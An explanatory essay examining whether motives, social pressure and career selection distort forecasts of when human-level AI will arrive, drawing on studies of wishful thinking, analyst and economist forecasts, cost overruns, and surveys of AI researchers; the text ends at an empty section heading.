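### Hope, fear and friends

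People who hope that AI will cure ageing have a reason to want it before they die. The Maes-Garreau law is the suspicion that people predict such technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. One reader of a blog post about Cotra's biological anchors model wrote that he used to think the desire to live to see AGI made many forecasts too early, but had come to believe that the biases ran the other way. Another reader, commenting on Taylor's essay, asked whether anyone could name a person who was rushing to build AGI because he was dying, and said that such people are mostly interested in having their bodies frozen.

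Fear's effect on forecasts is at least as hard to judge as hope's. A frightened person may see every new model as a sign that the end is near, or may take comfort in putting the whole subject off until 2080. Fear can also make people talk as if they expected AI soon when they don't. For example, a safety researcher who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years may reasonably spend most of her time preparing for that case, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem if AI comes early, so her work would make more difference. Her friends may think she expects AGI within ten years, but her median date could be 2060. One commenter thought this kind of planning might explain some of what looks like bias. Another replied that people should estimate how likely each outcome is before considering how much each one matters. That is sound advice, but it is easy to forget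 after several years of preparing for the early case.

Barnett thinks that people overestimate the influence of money on beliefs about AI and that friends and colleagues matter far more. He compares these beliefs to voting. Many billionaires support higher taxes on billionaires, at little financial risk, because one person's vote almost never changes their tax bill. An opinion about AGI also rarely costs anyone money, but the wrong one can lose a person friends. If Barnett is right, people's forecasts should depend more on what their friends and colleagues think than on what shares they own. This would apply to a university department full of sceptics as much as to a house full of AI safety researchers in Berkeley. His explanation would be difficult to prove, because people also choose their friends partly for their opinions, and friends exchange real information.

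Most people also want their work to matter. Someone who left medicine for AI safety would be sorry to learn that she did so 50 years too early, while an expert in another field would not want to hear that a machine will soon finish his life's work. Bouchard also mentions the appeal of millennialism, the belief that history is about to reach its climax, which gives a person a place in the most important events of all time. One commenter admitted that he had sometimes used short timelines as an excuse to avoid hard problems that take 50 years to solve, because the world might be about to change completely.

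### What a list of motives can show

None of these groups is neutral. A professor who dismisses a company's forecast because the company is selling something also has interests, as does a safety researcher who dismisses the professor's forecast.

The list can't show that any forecast is biased, for the reason Alexander gave. It also can't show which side has the stronger incentives overall, because nobody knows how to weigh a professor's fear of looking foolish against a founder's $270 million. The money need not have the larger effect. A founder may already be so rich that another $100 million means little to him, while the professor has to face his colleagues every day. One reader who commented on Cotra's model had tried adjusting for people's motives and found the adjustments easy to justify but repeatedly misleading.

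The list can help show where to look, for example at the dates engineers give before and after they sell their shares, or at the dates leaders give in documents for which investors can sue them. Alexander also suggested testing the social pressures by asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If many more of them hesitated to say "2030" in front of their colleagues than to say "2080", social pressure in the field would favour late dates, however much money there was in early ones.

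## How much do motives distort forecasts in other fields?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but psychologists and economists have measured how motives affect forecasts of card draws, company profits, economic growth and the cost of railways. Some studies find no effect, while others find that people with something to gain are regularly wrong in the direction that suits them.

### How a wish gets into an argument

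Psychologists once assumed that people often believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics pointed out that the same experimental results could be explained without motives. A student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting his pride, or he may usually get good marks and reasonably conclude that this exam was unusual. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to move past this dispute by describing how a motive could influence reasoning.

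Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion only if the case seems good enough. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember her past successes more easily than her failures, and think of reasons why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective, and doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda thinks that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

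If she is right, wishes should influence forecasts most where the evidence is mixed and nobody has settled what would count as an answer. Someone who wants sunshine tomorrow can't easily argue for it when the forecast is snow, but someone who wants a war to end "fairly soon" can make a respectable case from almost any week's news.

Kunda also reviewed experiments that gave people a reason to be accurate, for instance by telling them they would have to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in two of the experiments the warning worked only if it came before people saw the evidence, presumably because afterwards they had already decided what to notice. Wanting to be accurate also didn't help people who knew no better method, and it sometimes led them to give more weight to irrelevant information.

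### Wishful thinking in the laboratory

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but some voters may have backed Roosevelt because he seemed to be winning, and a voter's newspaper could have shaped both his preference and his forecast. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers determined which outcome participants would want and the participants had no real control over it. Only 17 reports met these criteria.

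Most of these experiments used games of chance. In the usual design, participants learn what share of a pack of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them points, then say whether they expect to draw one. In a 1953 version with undergraduates, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

| Task | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
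|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a chance event will happen | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| Rate the probability of a chance event, or one's confidence in it | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations (none) |
| Give a probability for a contest or similar event | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations (small) |

With odds 2.26 times as high, if half of people predict a marked card when it would lose them points, about 69% predict one when it would earn them points. This substantial effect disappears when people give a probability instead. If half the cards are marked, anyone can see that the probability is 50%, but a yes-or-no prediction is a guess, and people may as well guess the outcome they would enjoy. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported this "biased guessing" explanation. The largest effect in the review may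 therefore be weak evidence of what people believed.

Contests are more like the events that professional forecasters deal with, and the results are mixed. When one researcher divided people into two arbitrary teams for a darts game, each team rated its own chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than its opponents did. In another study, people who would earn $15 if a particular competitor won showed no wishful thinking until they learned that he had won the first round, after which they were too hopeful. This fits Kunda's account, because the first-round win gave them some evidence for the conclusion they wanted. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia experiment, people were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy subjects and too pessimistic on hard ones, so they showed no optimism overall.

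The average of 0.20 comes from only five experiments that used very different methods. The reviewers had to leave out two others that found no significant effect, because the reports gave too little data, so the true average may well be smaller.

Krizan and Windschitl suspect that wishes affect forecasts less than many other judgements because people know that the outcome will expose a bad forecast. Someone who makes a bad bet on the stock market will find out, while someone who overrates his own charm may never do so. The evidence for this is thin. Experiments that stressed accuracy or paid for it found almost as much wishful thinking in yes-or-no predictions as experiments that did neither, although too few experiments stressed or paid for accuracy to rule out a difference.

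Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Massey et al. (2011) followed football fans through a season, rewarded accurate predictions and gave plenty of feedback. The fans were as overoptimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. New information can improve a forecast, but it also gives fans more reasons to believe in their team.

The prizes in most of these experiments were a few dollars or a lottery ticket. Experimenters can't randomly assign people to careers that depend on a forecast, so evidence about larger incentives has to come from people who already have such careers.

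### Stock analysts

Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast company profits. Many of these houses also earn fees for helping companies sell shares to investors (underwriting), and optimistic forecasts make the shares easier to sell. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied how this incentive affected analysts' careers, using the forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000.

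The most accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious brokerage, and the least accurate were 62% more likely to move to a less prestigious one. But optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who mostly forecast higher profits than their peers were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These percentages are relative, so if an ordinary analyst had a 3% chance of moving up in a given year, an optimistic one would have a chance of nearly 6%.

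Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism mattered more, when his employer had underwritten the shares he covered. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market boom of 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik recount the best-known case from that period, in which Merrill Lynch parted with Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who could not go along with technology companies' projections, and hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to.

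This evidence shows that employers rewarded optimism, but not how much anyone changed a forecast to get the reward. If brokerage houses promote people who are optimistic by nature, selection alone will fill the top houses with optimists, even if every analyst is honest.

Comparing one analyst's forecasts for different companies avoids this problem, because a natural optimist should be optimistic about all of them. *Career concerns of banking analysts* makes this comparison for analysts who cover banks, some of which could one day employ them. Their first profit forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a bank that might hire them, and their last was relatively pessimistic. Their forecasts for banks unlikely to hire them showed no such pattern. Analysts who biased their forecasts more were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation.

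An optimistic early forecast makes a bank look good, and a low one just before the results lets the bank beat expectations. A sincere but hopeful analyst would have little reason to turn pessimistic at that point, so the pattern looks more like strategic forecasting than motivated reasoning. The comparison with other banks is essential, though, because economic forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff also drift downwards over time, and those economists have no obvious reason to flatter anyone.

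Analysts may also bias their forecasts to get information. Ke and Yu (2006) found results consistent with analysts using biased forecasts to win favour with managers, who then gave them better access to private information. An analyst who does this can end up more accurate, because the access improves accuracy more than the bias reduces it. The results held even at brokerage houses with no investment-banking business, and the effects on accuracy and job security were stronger when a company's profits were hard to predict.

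Incentives don't always favour optimism. According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, some analysts deliberately forecast too low so that their errors stay consistent, and consistent analysts are less likely to be demoted. An analyst who is always five cents too low is more useful to a careful investor than one who misses by three cents in either direction, because the investor can add five cents.

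### Economists who want attention

Economists who forecast growth rarely gain from the growth itself, but many gain from publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) presents a model in which employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity from being right when others are wrong.

Suppose 100 economists all believe that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 3%, a 30% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 1%, and that those who forecast correctly share a fixed amount of publicity equally. If all 100 say 3%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. An economist who switches to 1% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. Economists will therefore keep switching until every forecast brings the same expected publicity, which happens when 50 say 3%, 30 say 2% and 20 say 1%. Newspaper readers would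 then think the economists disagreed, even though all 100 hold the same beliefs about growth.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of US growth forecasts from the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* survey. They expected banks and industrial companies to care most about accuracy, and economists at these firms did stay closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, strayed furthest from the average. This probably made them less accurate, since the average was more accurate than almost every individual. But people who enjoy disagreeing with others may be more likely to work for themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the difference.

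Other forecasters have reason to stay close to the crowd. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared two theories of when forecasters should do this and when they should depart from the crowd.

Their first theory is about reputation. Suppose everyone expects 3% growth and an economist's private research points to 5%. She considers the research and the common view equally reliable, so her best estimate is 4%. If she publishes 4%, readers who think she is honest will infer that her research pointed to 5%. She expects growth to be 4%, so she expects her research to look wrong by one percentage point. If she publishes 3.5% instead, readers will infer that her research pointed to 4%, and she can expect to look better informed than she is.

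Readers who understand this trick will stop taking her number literally. In the theory, they can learn only whether her research pointed above or below the common view, not by how much, so her wish to look like a good forecaster makes her forecast less useful.

The second theory is about contests in which the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize. In such a contest, the same economist should publish a number slightly above 4%. This barely lowers her chance of being exactly right, because probabilities change little near the top of a bell curve, and it leaves her with noticeably fewer rivals to share the prize with.

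In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2011), Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen combined the two theories and fitted the result to 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that economists gave their private information a weight of 27%, when 13% would have been most accurate. If the common view was 3% growth and an economist's own research pointed to 5%, he would have published 3.54% instead of 3.26%. That is about twice as far from the common view, but it changes the forecast by only 0.28 percentage points.

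This fits the contest theory, but the economists may just have been overconfident about their own research, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that forecasts in a major anonymous survey were more spread out than those in the survey with names. If economists exaggerate to win publicity, anonymity should bring their forecasts closer together. It may not do so because busy forecasters send the same number to both surveys, or because the exaggeration is sincere. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual economists typically overreact to news, which would produce exaggerated forecasts even without a motive.

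There is also evidence that analysts herd toward the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokerage houses were more likely to fire inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for forecasts far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. This gives inexperienced analysts more reason to stay close to it.

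A forecaster's interests can also affect the direction of the forecast. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called these "wishful expectations", but couldn't tell whether the forecasters believed them or were doing what their companies wanted.

Even a consistent bias may have an innocent explanation. A finance ministry that would suffer more from overestimating its tax revenue than from underestimating it could sensibly prefer a low forecast. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that the standard statistical tests can't easily distinguish this caution from irrationality. Past bias is also a poor guide to future bias. Eva and Winkler found that many of the biases economists have reported in survey forecasts did not predict later errors, although a bias in interest-rate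 forecasts did.

### Late theses and expensive railways

Analysts and economists mostly forecast things they can't control. People make larger errors when they forecast their own work. In a 1994 study of the planning fallacy, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took more than 55, and just 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days. People who predicted when somebody else would finish a task didn't show the same optimism.

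A financial motive can make this error worse. In a 1997 study, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald found that taxpayers who expected a refund predicted earlier filing dates than other taxpayers did, and their predictions were too early by a wider margin.

Forecasters of large public projects also have financial and political motives. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, and his colleagues Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planners had estimated when governments decided to build them. The average overrun was 28% overall, 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for railways.

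Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that planners were lying to get projects approved. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners gain experience, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The argument is persuasive but not decisive, because Buehler's students had presumably missed deadlines before and were still too optimistic, though no one suspects them of lying.

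Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that selection could also produce overruns without optimism or lies. Suppose three railways will each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. If the government builds only the two that look cheapest, it will expect to spend $180 million but spend $200 million, an overrun of 11%. An auditor who looks only at finished railways would conclude that the engineers are biased, although their three estimates were correct on average.

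To distinguish lies from honest optimism, researchers need evidence of what planners believed at the time, such as internal estimates that differ from the published ones. Cost data alone can't distinguish them, even with more railways in the sample.

### Conditions that make the distortion worse

Kunda's account implies that wishes can influence answers more when a question is vague, and Ke and Yu's finding about hard-to-predict profits suggests that uncertainty may also make deliberate bias easier. Forecasts of AGI often have this problem because forecasters define the term so differently. The problem is less serious for narrower targets such as the automated coder.

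A long wait for the outcome probably also increases the distortion. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that analysts herd more when they forecast further ahead. Stock analysts usually learn within about a year whether they were right, and Buehler's students learned within a few months. Someone who forecasts human-level AI in 2050 may wait more than two decades.

Employers can reward accuracy only if they can measure it. Stock analysts could gain from optimistic forecasts, but inaccurate ones still damaged their careers, which presumably limited how optimistic they were. No AI company, university or think tank can yet promote someone for correctly predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

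The planning fallacy matters only for AI companies' forecasts of their own work. Two features of AI forecasts may reduce distortion more widely. First, surveys and panels mostly ask for probabilities, and in the laboratory wishes had little effect on the probabilities people gave, although the chances were usually easy to work out. Second, the pressure to herd may be weaker when there is no firm consensus to follow. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in the laboratory and found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. That conflicts somewhat with the evidence that analysts herd more over longer periods, and neither result comes from forecasts that take decades to resolve.

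None of these studies covers people forecasting a vaguely defined event decades ahead, with no prospect of being scored soon. A 28% cost overrun or a few percentage points in a darts game therefore can't show how many years to add to or subtract from a predicted date for AGI.

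## Do people with more at stake give earlier dates?

The most direct way to measure how much motives affect forecasts of human-level AI is to compare the dates given by people with more to gain and people with less. Researchers have compared forecasts by age, profession, seniority and region. People who work specifically on AGI have given much earlier dates than other people, but the samples are small, and the gap could have several causes other than motive.

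### Age and the Maes-Garreau law

Someone who hopes AI will save him from dying has more at stake in an early date than any shareholder. The Maes-Garreau law is the suspicion that people expect such technologies to arrive just within their own lifetimes, and it makes the effect of this hope on forecasts fairly easy to test. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the writer Joel Garreau.

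Maes looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She compared the year each person predicted with the year that person would turn seventy, and the two years reportedly matched every time. The story is third-hand, though. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data. Kelly's own small search supported only the much weaker claim that many people expect these technologies within their lifetimes.

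Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) gathered a larger collection of predictions, which gives a better test. It contains 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave or implied a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these. Twelve of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly across the 60 years around those deaths, about nine would have fallen in that window. An earlier version of the test, in Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37.

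AI Impacts used a later version of the same dataset to test whether older people expect AI sooner. If everyone expected it in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 70-year-old would say 10, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in people's answers.

These results count against the strict law, but they don't rule out wishful thinking. A 30-year-old who longs for AI has no reason to predict that it won't arrive until he is 80. If he and a 70-year-old both predict it in ten years, hope may have influenced both forecasts even though age made no difference. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, so the law could be false for forecasts of AI and true for forecasts of copying minds.

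As another test, AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about both, and its anonymised data are public, so anyone could run this test on well over a thousand people. The published results give only weak evidence. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave earlier dates than everyone else, and Grace and colleagues report that they were also more hopeful, with a median 15% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% for other regions. But when asked directly about human extinction or a similar disaster, they gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for people from North America and Europe. Their greater worry makes it harder to attribute their early dates to hope.

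### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is better known for a different finding, that experts and non-experts predict almost the same dates. People who have built careers in AI have more at stake than journalists and amateurs, and they also know more. If both groups gave almost the same dates, neither stakes nor knowledge would seem to make much difference, unless their effects cancelled out.

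Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, and he had to judge whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. He and Sotala then counted 62 experts and 33 non-experts. Twenty-one of the experts (34%) and 13 of the non-experts (39%) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts added anything.

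Four years later, Katja Grace noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she explains that they had apparently misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction. One of its categories was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and 33 did not. Sotala thought this must be what had happened, and he and Armstrong accepted that the finding rested on an error.

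The misreading put some people in both groups. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was classed as an expert when he gave only a date and as a non-expert when he gave reasons for it. The same happened to Brooks and to the AI pioneers I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, were classed as non-experts, while the magazine writer Brad Darrach was classed as an expert.

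Armstrong and Sotala had therefore unintentionally shown that predictions given with reasons look much like predictions given without them. Grace doesn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil's date hardly depends on whether he mentions computer hardware on a given occasion. The error doesn't affect the finding that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use the column.

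Armstrong later redid the comparison using four groups from AI Impacts: AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists (people known for writing or speaking about the distant future) and everyone else. The groups' forecasts no longer looked alike, though he warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
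| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still thought that every group except "everyone else" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that "20 years" is a safe answer, because it makes the forecaster's work seem relevant and he will probably have retired before anyone can prove him wrong. This explanation fits a professor of 50 better than a student of 25. People may also say 20 years because it is a round number that means "not soon, but not never".

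Sarma and colleagues still cite this pattern in their 2026 review, calling it "moving horizon" bias, though they warn that the dataset is limited. The newer surveys don't fit the pattern well. The median wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 years in the December 2024 survey, but it would have stayed about the same if researchers always placed human-level AI at the same comfortable distance. A wish for a safe distance also can't explain why some company leaders now forecast a wait of only two or three years, because everyone will soon see whether they were right.

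### AGI researchers and everyone else

The best-known evidence that people closest to AGI predict it earliest comes from AI Impacts, which sorted people who had made predictions into four groups. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) describes the sorting as quick and imprecise. A colleague of Grace's did it from his own knowledge of the field and some searching online. He didn't think he had looked at people's predictions while sorting them, but he probably already knew some.

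The table covers predictions made since 2000. The medians come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and the group sizes from its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. Each person's date is the first year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

| Group | Number | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
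| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The median forecast among AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median among other AI researchers, and 11 of the 13 AGI researchers gave dates earlier than that median. A few extreme forecasts don't account for the gap. The most optimistic AGI researchers gave dates about five years earlier than the most optimistic of the other AI researchers, and the gap grew to at least 60 years among the least optimistic.

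A critic of short timelines would expect this, because people who have staked their careers on AGI have the most to gain if others believe it is close. But 13 people is a very small group, and they made their predictions at different times over more than a decade. The date of 2101 for everyone else comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about outsiders in general. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found little difference between computer scientists and academics in other fields.

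Predictions that people volunteer are also unrepresentative. Grace notes that people who make public predictions have shorter timelines than people in more random surveys. A likely reason, given by a commenter on Armstrong's blog post, is that someone who thinks AI is close is more likely to consider the date worth discussing. If this tendency is stronger in one profession than in another, their published dates could differ even if the two professions hold the same views.

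Futurists' dates are also hard to interpret because, Grace says, the line between a futurist and someone who merely talks about the future is sometimes blurry. She says her colleague may have counted people as futurists partly because they made confident claims about technology. If so, the group would have early dates almost by definition.

### Industry, academia and seniority

The large surveys of AI researchers have far more respondents than the MIRI dataset, and respondents don't have to volunteer a prediction in public. If money shortens timelines, people in industry should give earlier dates than academics. The paper on the 2023 survey doesn't report dates by sector, which would be the most relevant comparison, but it does report what the two groups expect from HLMI. Respondents in industry were slightly more hopeful, giving a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome,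 compared with 10% in academia. Both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

Grace and colleagues divided some of their respondents into four groups by time in the field and four groups by number of citations, and found that neither had a significant effect on HLMI dates. A researcher with 20 years in AI and thousands of citations has more invested in its importance than a new PhD student. If that investment led people to give much earlier dates, these comparisons would probably have shown some sign of it, although the groups were small.

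Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than others in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A financial explanation doesn't fit this difference either, because there is no obvious reason they would gain more from an early date than researchers educated elsewhere. The difference might come from culture, the news people read or how they interpret the question.

The second wave of LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters, included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers in late summer 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between these four groups' beliefs. An economist at a university and an engineer at a technology company have quite different financial interests, so the lack of systematic differences counts against the idea that such interests strongly affect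 forecasts.

The comparison doesn't count decisively against the charge of motivated reasoning. It covered forecasts of AI progress and its effects, and the panel didn't answer its main AGI question until 2026. Industry professionals also may not own shares in an AI company. Small differences would be hard to detect, too. Suppose people's median dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 20 years within each group. With 57 people in one group and 60 in the other, a real gap of less than about seven years could easily be mistaken for chance.

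Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a forum copy of the report, also note that the Institute later corrected an error about a question that involved predicting other people's judgements. Such questions are poorly suited to comparing groups, because an economist and an engineer who disagree about AI may still give the same date if they are both predicting what the whole panel will decide.

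The gaps are larger between groups that differ more in knowledge and outlook. The experts on the LEAP panel expect much faster progress than the public does, and company leaders expect faster progress still. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's forecasts with claims by leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Since the panel's industry professionals give forecasts similar to those of its other experts, the leaders seem to be unusual even within industry. They have the most money at stake, but few people would found or run an AGI company if they thought AGI was 50 years away.

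Many safety researchers don't want AGI soon. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, asked when people should build AGI rather than when they expected it. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, so this is weak evidence. But if their answers are typical of the field, wishful thinking should make safety researchers' dates later. A critic who thinks their dates are too early has to blame something else, such as fear, attention or the views of their friends.

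### How selection alone can produce early dates

People who choose to work on AI may have expected human-level AI sooner than others did even before they entered the field. Suppose a large class of students reads the same evidence about AI. Their honest estimates of the time to human-level AI follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 15 years, so about two-thirds say between 25 and 55 years. Only the fifth with the shortest estimates find the subject urgent enough to make a career of it.

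Those students all gave estimates below about 27 years. Their mean estimate is

40 − 15 × φ(z) / 0.2

where z is the cut-off for the earliest fifth, 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, about 0.28. This gives 19 years. The four-fifths who chose other careers have a mean of about 45 years. A survey of people in the field would therefore find a date 21 years earlier than a survey of the whole class, although nobody reasoned from a motive and nobody changed his mind.

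Real selection is weaker because people also choose careers for the pay, the mathematics or the city. If forecasts and the inclination to enter the field both follow bell curves, and *r* is the correlation between an earlier forecast and a stronger inclination, the average forecast shifts by only *r* × 21 years. With a correlation of 0.3, people in the field would say about 34 years on average, instead of the 19 years that a correlation of 1 would give.

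The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how strong selection would have to be to explain the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the MIRI dataset. In the example, the gap between those who enter and those who don't is *r* × 26 years, so an 18-year gap would require a correlation of about 0.7. That is high, but about 0.35 would be enough if the original estimates had a standard deviation of 30 years.

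It is quite plausible that people who expected AGI soon were much more likely to become AGI researchers in that period. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the people they polled at two AGI conferences in Oxford in 2012 as mostly doing technical work and, as a group, believing that AI research should return from technical details to general intelligence. Someone who thought general intelligence was a century away would have had little reason to attend.

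The example also shows that the truth need not lie halfway between two groups' forecasts. If 40 years is the fairest reading of the evidence, people in the field are 21 years too early and everyone else is five years too late. AI Impacts used this reasoning to argue that most of any selection bias should be in the small group of AGI researchers. It also found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, who made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 in the MIRI dataset. It concluded that combined predictions were probably too early, by roughly a matter of decades, though it said expertise was hard to rule out as an explanation for the gap.

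AI Impacts thinks the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups, because it saw few reasons to expect effects in the opposite direction. But the bias could be larger than the gap if working on AGI teaches people how difficult it is and so makes their dates later. For example, if selection made a group's dates 25 years earlier and experience then made them seven years later, the gap would be only 18 years.

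Hiring and funding can also select for short timelines. A company trying to build AGI will probably prefer an engineer who thinks it can succeed soon, and a foundation that considers AI urgent may favour applicants who agree. Suppose a foundation receives 100 equally good applications, half of them from people with short timelines. If it accepts 40% of the applications from that half and 20% of the rest, 20 of its 30 grants will go to people with short timelines. A survey of its grantees would then make short timelines look like the majority view among people who study the subject.

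This kind of selection can become an incentive, because applicants who realise what the foundation likes have a reason to give earlier dates, or at least to keep quiet about late ones. The foundation might not intend this, and may just find proposals more convincing when they come from people who share its views.

Universities can also select for people who give later dates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of researchers at AI companies and universities, found that academics described their own environment as sceptical. They attributed this to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to a peer review system that rewards criticism. One called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia". Young researchers who expect AGI soon may find companies more welcoming, and when they leave, the average forecast in their department gets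 later.

### Better information, optimism and colleagues

People inside AI companies may also give earlier dates because they know more. They see new systems months before the public does, and the interview study lists closeness to the newest capabilities as one cause of the divide between companies and universities.

If that is the reason, other people's dates should move towards those of AGI researchers, and to some extent they have. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. That is about two-thirds of the way to 2033, the median for AGI researchers in the MIRI dataset, though the comparison is rough because the definitions differ.

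But the AGI researchers in that dataset made their predictions between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before today's large language models, so they can't have seen the evidence that later changed other researchers' minds. They may have had a good general sense of how fast computers would improve, or been right to give early dates for reasons that had little to do with their work. Beliefs can also spread through a field because they are fashionable, which would bring outsiders closer to insiders even if the insiders had no special knowledge.

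The planning fallacy could produce the same gap without any special knowledge. An AGI researcher who underestimates how long his own project will take will also predict AGI too early, since his project is supposed to produce it. Grace considered whether the shapes of the groups' distributions could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers suffered from the planning fallacy, their waiting times might be a fixed fraction of everyone else's, such as half. If selection were responsible, their distribution should look like the early part of other AI researchers' distribution. Expertise might produce a narrower band of dates, or rule out some dates. All of these would produce similar graphs, and all roughly fit the data.

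Researchers could test for the planning fallacy more directly by asking staff at each AI company when their own company will reach a milestone and when its closest rival will. If staff at two rival companies each expect their own company to get there two years before the other, they can't both be right, and at least some of them are probably too optimistic. If they give the same early date for both companies, the planning fallacy is a poor explanation for that date, because it affects only people's forecasts of their own work.

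Colleagues can also influence a forecast. In the interview study, one participant said that even people at AI companies who don't believe in AGI discuss these questions at work. But a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the automation of their own research at all. A newcomer to an AI company will therefore hear more arguments for early dates than at a university, and will also learn which opinions colleagues approve of.

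### Asking the same people before and after

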